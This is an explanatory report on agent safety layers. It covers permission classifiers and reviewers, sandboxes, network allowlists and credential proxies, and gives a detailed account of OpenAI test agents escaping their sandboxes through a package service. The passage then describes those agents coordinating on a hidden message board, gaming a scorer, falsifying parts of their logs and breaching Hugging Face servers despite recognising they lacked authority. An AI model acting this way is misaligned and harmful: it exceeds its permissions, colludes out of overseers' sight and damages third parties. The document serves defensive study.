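Anthropic measured how often the classifier allowed dangerous actions (misses) and blocked harmless ones (false alarms), using three sets of tool calls. The first contained 10,000 ordinary calls from its employees' work. The second contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

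| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. It reduces false alarms by clearing some flagged actions, but it adds misses when it clears one that should have been blocked.

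The most important figure, 17%, comes from the smallest set. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52. A standard 95% range for the underlying rate, the Wilson interval, is

```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 9/52, n = 52, z = 1.96:
19.6% ± 10.2%, or 9.4% to 29.7%
```

The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from below one in ten to nearly one in three. The same formula gives a range of 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms.

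These ranges account only for chance. The 52 actions don't include any that everybody overlooked, and those might also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set when it tuned the first stage, so the classifier could do worse on new cases.

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistaken. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are overeager. Auto mode would block about 8 of them and let about 2 through, but it would also block 40 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be justified. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. If every block interrupted the user, people would probably learn to approve these prompts without checking them as well.

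### Mistaking related consent for consent to the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for review). The agent then attempted a force-push, which replaces the version on the server and can destroy other people's work. The user's instruction was about the same pull request but didn't mention replacing the history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next action.

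To avoid this error, the classifier would have to check whether the consent covers the action's target and extent as well as its subject. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to make it do this, but every version it tested made the classifier worse overall. A stricter reading of consent would presumably also block obvious steps that users expect a short request to cover.

By August, the company had added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, that auto mode's classifier is never supposed to approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

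### People and auto mode on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how much the alternative would miss. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a custom environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the prompt did no harm.

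The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the other two cells below follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, because it compares people doing the same kind of work at different points in a session.

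The study is weaker evidence of how users behave on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and might have read a prompt more carefully if it had threatened months of their work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so a classifier could probably judge them more easily than a request with an unclear scope. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the study repeated a small number of them, the 1,053 sessions test auto mode much less thoroughly than they test people.

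Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These aren't rates for ordinary use, since the sample included only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

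Anthropic then hired Apollo Research to attack the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that worked. Anthropic revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%.

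The revised classifier did better on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it saw. But Apollo ran the same attacks against both versions, so the 7% doesn't show how the revised classifier would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

Anthropic reported all these results about its own product while making it the default for most subscribers. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for independent confirmation. He was most doubtful about attacks in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious software package before running the tests. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production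 systems themselves.

### An independent test that found 81% misses

The best-known independent figure, from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much worse than Anthropic's. In April 2026, the researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

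Each request had a fixed set of items the agent was allowed to change. For "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them would have affected at least one off-limits item. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

The figure combines two different failures:

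| Actions | Off-limits actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Shell commands, which the classifier reviews | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The simulation partly explains the file edits. Ji and colleagues represented the jobs and stored files as lists in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list, which counted as deleting the file. With a real storage service, editing a local list would delete nothing. But some projects do control servers or data through files in the project folder, where an unreviewed edit can cause real damage. Removing stored files, one of the four kinds of task, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64%.

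The 70.3% for shell commands is harder to dismiss. It exceeds Anthropic's 17% mainly because of the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items with similar names next to each other, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work and had seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable. Vague wording doesn't seem to be the main cause of the misses, because auto mode missed 80.8% of off-limits actions even when the request was an explicit command.

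The classifier's restricted view probably contributed to these misses. It needed the list of jobs and their owners to know that `job-dev-4812-s` was off limits, but the harness removes the tool results that contained the list. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier judged actions by their scale instead. It missed 94.4% of off-limits actions when the request named one item and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, though differences between the kinds of task explain part of this gap.

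Auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the permitted shell commands in this test. It raised the share of tasks the agent finished safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. The study covers one agent model, one run per request and a classifier that Anthropic has since changed. A language model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with its judgment on 44. The result is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily work, but it shows that the classifier was unreliable at telling a user's own items from similar ones nearby.

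### Commands that don't reveal their effects

A person or model who reads only a command can't always tell whether it is harmful. Programmers often type `make clean` to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile, and may include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested approval by a second model on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The agent ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code's auto mode guarded it, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna instead of the usual Claude classifier. With this set-up, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

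The team's own system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it:

1. The software saves a copy of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there, without network access, and records what the command reads and changes.
3. It condenses the record into a short report on changed files, attempted connections and access to passwords.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the software restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

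When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and judging model, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. On SABER, an existing benchmark whose dangers are less deeply hidden, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Stricter judgement was no substitute for the report in the team's own harness. When the judging model read only the conversation and the command, it reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts. With the report, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts.

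The team built the hidden-harm tasks itself, so they suit its method, and none of the tests included an attacker who adapted to that method. A malicious tool could run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later. The method also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, so it won't work for the office assistant's emails. For `send_mail`, the harness can at least check the recipients and contents before sending.

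### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex also lets a model approve actions in the user's place, but it runs the agent in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks its network access. The agent can act inside the sandbox without asking. When it needs to do something outside, such as reach a website, it has to request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent.

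Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation shows that the reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does:

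| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Calls that no allow rule covers, except edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Tool results | Hidden from the classifier | Included where relevant |
| What the agent wrote | Only its tool calls | Its tool calls and visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Looking things up | The harness supplies some facts | The reviewer can make read-only checks |
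| Repeated refusals | Hands over to the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

OpenAI's reviewer could therefore check a list of jobs to see who owns a particular job, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But this ability also exposes the reviewer, like the agent, to hostile text in tool results. Trębacz and colleagues say that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

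In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The last figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users approve, but it is weak evidence of safety, because it would also be high if both users and the reviewer approved too much. None of these rates is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real actions.

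Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from review, and OpenAI exempts everything the sandbox permits. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's reviewer would not check it.

### Whether a guard repeats the agent's mistakes

Both companies have used their own models to review their own agents. This could be a weakness if the agent and the guard misread the same requests. The probability of harm is

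```
P(harm) = P(agent proposes it) × P(guard allows it, given that the agent proposed it)
```

Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of ambiguous tasks and a guard misses 10% of dangerous actions on average. Harm occurs in 1% of those tasks if their errors are unrelated, but in 10%, the same as with no guard, if the guard always misreads the request in the same way as the agent. The guard's miss rate on a general test set doesn't show which case is closer to reality. An overeager agent proposes a harmful action mainly when it has misjudged that action, so the harmful actions that reach the guard may be the same ones that similar models misjudge.

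The published tests don't settle how much it matters whether the agent and the guard are related models. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Anthropic had named as its classifier, and the guard missed 70.3% of the off-limits commands it reviewed. But no unrelated guard judged the same commands, so the shared model may not be the cause. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and the guard came from different developers, and most of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Neither model had information about what the tool would do, and choosing a guard from another company doesn't supply that information.

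There is also evidence that a guard model related to the agent can catch what the agent misses. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the signs that a system was real, which the model had largely overlooked during its July incident. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The main agent, under pressure to finish, tends to treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

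People seem to share some of the blind spots too. In the tester study, people stopped 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A less tired reviewer might stop more, but the study gives little reason to rely on an ordinary user to catch what auto mode misses.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that deliberately hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They don't present Auto-review as protection against such a model.

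Researchers could measure how many more harmful actions a guard model misses when it comes from the same model family as the agent. They would record the harmful actions that one agent proposes and give them, with identical information, to guards from the same family and from others. A developer can run the same test on its own agent before choosing a guard. If all the guards miss the same actions, switching guards is less likely to help than providing better information about what a command will do, or running the agent in an environment where the command can't do much damage.

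## Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

In the worst case for the office assistant, the model acts on the planted sentence, a gap in the rules lets the call through, the reviewing model approves it, and the attacker's shell command runs. That command can start other programs, which can act without the harness's permission. What they can do depends on the machine, the network and the accounts they can use. Limits on these apply to every call, including those nobody foresaw.

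### Isolating the assistant's programs

An operating system runs each program as a process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory and grants or refuses requests to open files and network connections. By default, a process's access depends on the user account that started it. Coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out.

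The mildest form of process isolation gives the assistant its own account, without administrator rights, and limits which requests the kernel will accept from it. A hostile command can't read another program's memory or change the system's settings, but it can still read any file that is open to every account and connect to any address. Removing administrator rights can still help. When Daytona (2026), a company that provides sandboxes, told customers to replace access keys that a flaw might have exposed, customers whose sandboxes gave programs no administrator rights were not at risk.

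A container goes further by giving a group of processes their own view of the file system and network. The payroll file doesn't appear in that view unless somebody puts it there. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a process that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that simulates the hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly enough to use for a single task.

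Mark Cavage, the president of Docker, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that containers don't suit agents. Developers normally build a container once and leave it unchanged while it runs, but an agent starts by installing packages and modifying files. Cavage has an interest in this argument because Docker sells a microVM product, Docker Sandboxes, but the argument is still reasonable. An agent that installs its own software needs broad rights inside its environment, which make an escape easier.

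Inside a microVM, the hostile command could delete everything, install what it needed and run for hours without affecting the rest of the office's computers. But the assistant also needs to receive the supplier's document, usually through a folder shared with the host, the machine that runs the microVM. Isolation can also fail at that folder. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a critical flaw in Docker Sandboxes on Apple computers that let code inside the virtual machine read and change files outside the shared folder.

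### Choosing which files to share

According to DZone, Docker Sandboxes let a developer share one project folder with an agent, which can't access any other files on the host. The office could share a read-only folder that contains only the supplier's document, and an empty folder where the assistant can write the summary. If every other check has failed, the hostile command can still read a document that the supplier already has and put something harmful in the summary folder, but it can't read the payroll file.

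NVIDIA's security team considers it mandatory to block an agent from writing files outside its workspace, but only recommends blocking it from reading files outside the workspace. This priority makes sense for a programmer's computer, where an attacker who can write files may be able to take over the machine. The office assistant's main risk is a leak, so limits on what it can read matter at least as much.

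A read-only setting has to cover every path to a folder. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), Docker Sandboxes applied the setting to one path but left the same folder writable through another.

### Lists of permitted network addresses

A network allowlist specifies which addresses programs in the sandbox may contact. A gateway outside the sandbox blocks every other connection, so the hostile command can't send anything directly to the attacker's server. NVIDIA lists this control first among its mandatory controls.

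The command can still use every service on the list. If the list includes the office's mail server, and that server accepts mail for any recipient, the command can email a stranger without calling `send_mail`. The mail server therefore has to enforce the recipient rule too. Allowing a public file-sharing site is worse, because the attacker can open an account there and the gateway can't distinguish it from the office's account.

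The gateway also has to cover every kind of traffic. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web connections but not to the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup can carry a small amount of data to whoever runs the server that answers it.

Some permitted services contact other addresses on request. The agent can therefore reach the addresses on the list and any others those services will contact for it, directly or through other services. Even a list with one entry can give the agent access to the whole internet if that entry is a service that fetches any address it receives.

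### Credentials the agent never sees

To read its user's mail, the assistant has to prove to the mail server that it has permission, usually with a secret key or token. If the token is inside the sandbox, the hostile command can copy it. A credential proxy keeps it outside:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request without the real token.
2. The proxy, running outside the sandbox, checks where the request is going.
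3. If the destination is approved for that token, the proxy adds it and forwards the request.
4. The proxy returns the server's answer to the sandbox.

The hostile command can't steal the token, but it can make requests through the proxy for as long as it runs. It can read the user's whole mailbox if the token allows that, whereas a token that can only send mail to the user limits the harm to unwanted mail. The proxy therefore needs narrow credentials as well as a secure place to keep them.

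Once a credential has leaked, its lifetime and its permissions both affect how much damage it can do. In an experiment at Stony Brook University, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 software packages containing decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100, bots used 93% of the Amazon keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. The median time was 51 seconds. Expiring the keys after five minutes would therefore have been too late to protect 93% of those accounts.

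Short lifetimes would have helped more with the OpenAI keys. Bots tested these keys and then mostly left them alone for weeks, until somebody emptied an account in under a day. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys. Narrow permissions stopped this kind of theft. Nobody ran up usage on any OpenAI or Anthropic key with restricted permissions. Bots constantly search the public sites where the researchers planted the keys, so a token leaked to a single attacker might stay unused for longer.

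### What must hold for the guarantee

With the payroll file outside the sandbox and no credential available inside that can fetch it, no shell command can send it to a stranger. This limit covers every input, but only if four things hold:

- The kernel and the virtual machine software have no flaw that the agent can exploit.
- The configuration matches what the office intended, including after updates and restarts.
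- Every service that the agent can reach refuses to do more than the office intended.
- Every program that later opens the agent's output treats it as untrusted.

The limit doesn't depend on the model's intentions, but a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in one of these components. Agents at OpenAI found several such flaws in July 2026.

### The boundary OpenAI relied on

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran the test without the production classifiers that block high-risk cyber work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the models also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviewers used in OpenAI's products. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the activity came from the other, an internal research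 model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access, but only to fetch packages. OpenAI assumed that a sandbox able to reach only this service couldn't reach the internet.

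The assumption had already failed in training. In May, agents with tasks that depended on missing files started leaving notes for each other on the package service. By 26 May, some had found a flaw that let them send internet requests through the service. In June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage, then rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and blocked the known flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

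On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got around those controls through the package service, which OpenAI had permitted.

### From a message board to an attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Writing to the board required only the permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating with each other.

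Most of the agents on the board had tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer also checked how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because the scorer would accept the answers they could already produce.

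On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them on the board. Keeping OpenAI's own credentials out of the sandbox would not have prevented this. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, take full control of at least one, and download four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

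Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their authority. One paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

METR's work is independent evidence, but it has limits. Three researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used free credits worth about $400,000. It did not check OpenAI's own report.

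### How the two companies detected it

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew then that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network. Investigators stopped the active tests and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, 56 days after its agents had first reached the internet through the package service.

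Earlier warning signs had not led anyone to end the tests permanently. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The alerts worked, at least in part, but staff had no rule for when an alert had to stop a test.

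### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and required a microVM for every workload there. At first it blocked all outbound connections from these workloads. Under the new design, high-risk workloads are not allowed internet access, even through another service, except to a controlled store of cached web content for specific tasks. Two separate network barriers enforce this, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines, so a failure in one doesn't open the other. OpenAI also uses its own models to test these barriers regularly, because later changes can reopen a gap.

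The cache also needs careful control. In May, agents in a different training run used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face with exposed credentials. An intermediary that only returns stored pages is much safer than one that forwards requests to other sites.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left out. With Codex's system prompt and harness, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of the original level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records that OpenAI tested. These are preliminary results from the company itself, and researchers wrote the new test after they knew what had gone wrong.

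OpenAI's agents had far more opportunity to find a way out than an office assistant has. In its tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, told them to exploit software, and gave some far more computing time than customers get. But the design error was ordinary. A package service that held only approved software and had no internet connection would have closed that route to Hugging Face, whatever flaws the agents found in the service. It would not have stopped them from exchanging messages or attacking OpenAI's own network.

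### Other ways a sandbox fails

A configuration can differ from what its owner intended. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises had internet access from the start, so its models didn't have to break out. A setting can also lapse later. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes blocked one type of network message when it created a network but didn't restore the block after a restart.

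Trusted software outside the sandbox can act on a file written inside it. Programming tools, for example, may run commands listed in a project's configuration files, and NVIDIA warns that they often do so outside the sandbox. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* describes a flaw that could let a malicious container overwrite files on the host when somebody used Docker's copy command. Hugging Face's servers failed in a similar way when they processed a dataset an agent had uploaded. The office assistant's output folder carries the same risk if the user's computer automatically runs code in the files it opens there.

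A proxy can also release a credential to a destination that nobody approved. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, a security company, found such a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which Docker patched on 30 November 2026. It affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Developers could set up an agent with a kit from another supplier, and they approved the destinations that could receive each key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, later runs checked only that the developer had approved the service, not the destination. If a malicious update to the kit changed the address, the proxy would send the real key there without asking, even if the sandbox's isolation worked perfectly. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

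At least six flaws affecting Docker Sandboxes became public in 2026, which shows that an office has to keep a sandbox up to date and test it like any other software. The number of flaws doesn't mean the product is worse than its competitors, since researchers may have examined it more closely.

Each class of failure has a matching response, with its own cost:

| Failure | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
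| The configuration differs from the intended limit | Refuse everything by default, and test the limits from inside the sandbox after each update and restart | Tests need upkeep, and new tasks fail until somebody adds the access they need |
| A permitted service gives wider reach | Cut the service's own internet access and stock it in advance | Staff have to choose and update the contents, and the agent can't install anything else |
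| Outside software acts on the agent's files | Block changes to configuration files, and open the output in another sandbox | The agent can't change settings even when the user asks, and using its work takes longer |
| A proxy releases a credential to the wrong place | Tie each credential to exact destinations, and ask again when they change | A supplier's new address breaks the tool until somebody approves it |

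NVIDIA recommends that a person approve every action that would break the sandbox's isolation, with no option to approve once and allow all later cases. That closes the gap left by broad "always allow" rules but brings back approval fatigue. The advice is practical only if exceptions are rare, so the office has to give the sandbox enough access for ordinary work. An assistant that only summarises documents needs very little access, but an agent that builds software may need new packages every day, so its owner has to choose between letting approvals slow it down and giving it more access.

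### Logging and shutdown

When a limit fails, the office needs to be able to stop the agent and find out what it did. The office therefore has to store the log where the agent can't change it. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their record, for instance by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used.

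The log also has to contain enough detail to reveal misuse. In the Docker flaw, the log recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that the proxy had attached a key, so a theft looked like ordinary traffic. A useful entry for the office assistant would include the destination, the credential used and the amount of data sent.

A shutdown has to end the running programs, cancel their credentials and preserve the evidence, which can take longer than expected. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company by model or type of task. The investigation and repairs also delayed its main training runs.

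OpenAI now also requires staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will interrupt some harmless experiments. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left time to stop them. But an agent can send a payroll file out of the office in less than a second, so a 30-minute response would be too late to prevent that kind of harm.

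## What training and guardrails each contribute when combined

An office that has a trained model, rules on its tool calls and a sandbox needs to know how much risk remains with all three in place. For one kind of harm, such as mailing the payroll file to a stranger, the earlier formula for an agent and its guard needs a third factor for the environment:

```
P(harm) = P(the model makes the harmful call)
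        × P(the check passes it, given that the model made it)
        × P(the environment lets it take effect, given that the check passed it)
```

Training lowers the first factor, rules and reviewers lower the second, and sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials lower the third. Because the risk is the product of the three, halving any one of them halves the risk, and if one is zero for every input, the risk is zero whatever the other two are.

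### Why separately measured rates can mislead

The last two factors are conditional because each layer faces only the attacks that got past the one before. Suppose 90% of the planted instructions an office receives are crude and 10% are subtle:

| | Crude attacks | Subtle attacks | Average over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes the harmful call | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Check passes it | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |
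| Environment lets it take effect | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| All three happen | 0.001% | 4% | 0.4% |

A developer who tested each layer separately on the same mix of attacks would get the first three averages. Multiplying them gives 0.017%, or about 1 attack in 6,000. The true figure is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, because the same subtle attacks tend to get through every layer. They make up 10% of all attacks, 69% of the harmful calls and 98% of the calls that pass the check.

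The error can also go in the opposite direction if the check is best at catching the attacks that fool the model. A fixed rule on recipients avoids this problem because it applies equally to crude and subtle attacks.

Anthropic's counts from its study of paid testers imply that 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the testers and auto mode. If their errors had been unrelated, about 100 would have got past both. The difference is small mainly because the testers missed nearly all the dangerous commands.

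The formula also covers only a single call, and an agent can try again after a check blocks it. If the check misses 10% of harmful calls and the agent makes three different attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 27%, assuming the check's errors are independent.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, ran commercial coding agents with and without their guards. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

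According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03% of runs in Codex's Full Access mode and in 5.83% with Auto-review. That is 137 and 42 failures, each out of 720 runs, so there were about 31% as many failures with Auto-review. This is a rough estimate of the second and third factors together, since Auto-review also comes with Codex's sandbox.

The reviewer's score in OpenAI's own tests was a poor guide to the combined system's failure rate. The reviewer missed only 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in those tests. Multiplying 19.03% by 0.7% predicts a failure rate of 0.13%, but the measured rate was 44 times higher. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain much of the gap. Some harmful actions may also never have reached the reviewer, because it checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

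For the newest Claude models, the average failure rate was 0.09% with permission checks switched off. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it represents two failures in 2,160 runs. A guard that did nothing would still have had about a 14% chance of showing no failures, so the test provides very little evidence of what auto mode adds against injections.

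On these attacks, the choice of model mattered more than whether it had a guard. Claude without a guard failed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol with one.

But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so every model in the test faced transferred attacks. The 0.09% doesn't measure how Opus 5 would do against attacks tuned against it, and GPT-5.6 Sol might also fail more often against attacks made for it.

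Another reason for caution is that Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in the article that announced auto mode as the default. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic helped prevent it from tuning to the test, but it could still have reported results selectively. Both products used plain browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, and OpenAI's models failed more often on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared. Anthropic also did not report how many of the users' tasks each agent finished, and an agent that refuses too much would score well if tested only on attacks.

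### Rules, approval and data tracking together

A test must add and remove layers while keeping everything else the same to separate their contributions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports such a test, with 13 office and industrial tasks and 12 tools, including one that changes equipment settings. A separate program judged, independently of the defences, whether each action went beyond the user's request.

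The strongest of the four monitors permits only the tool calls and arguments the current task needs, and blocks data from leaving once the agent has read something confidential. Another layer tracks whether the run has taken in outside text. If it has, a person must approve even minor changes. Otherwise, the person reviews only severe actions, such as running a shell command.

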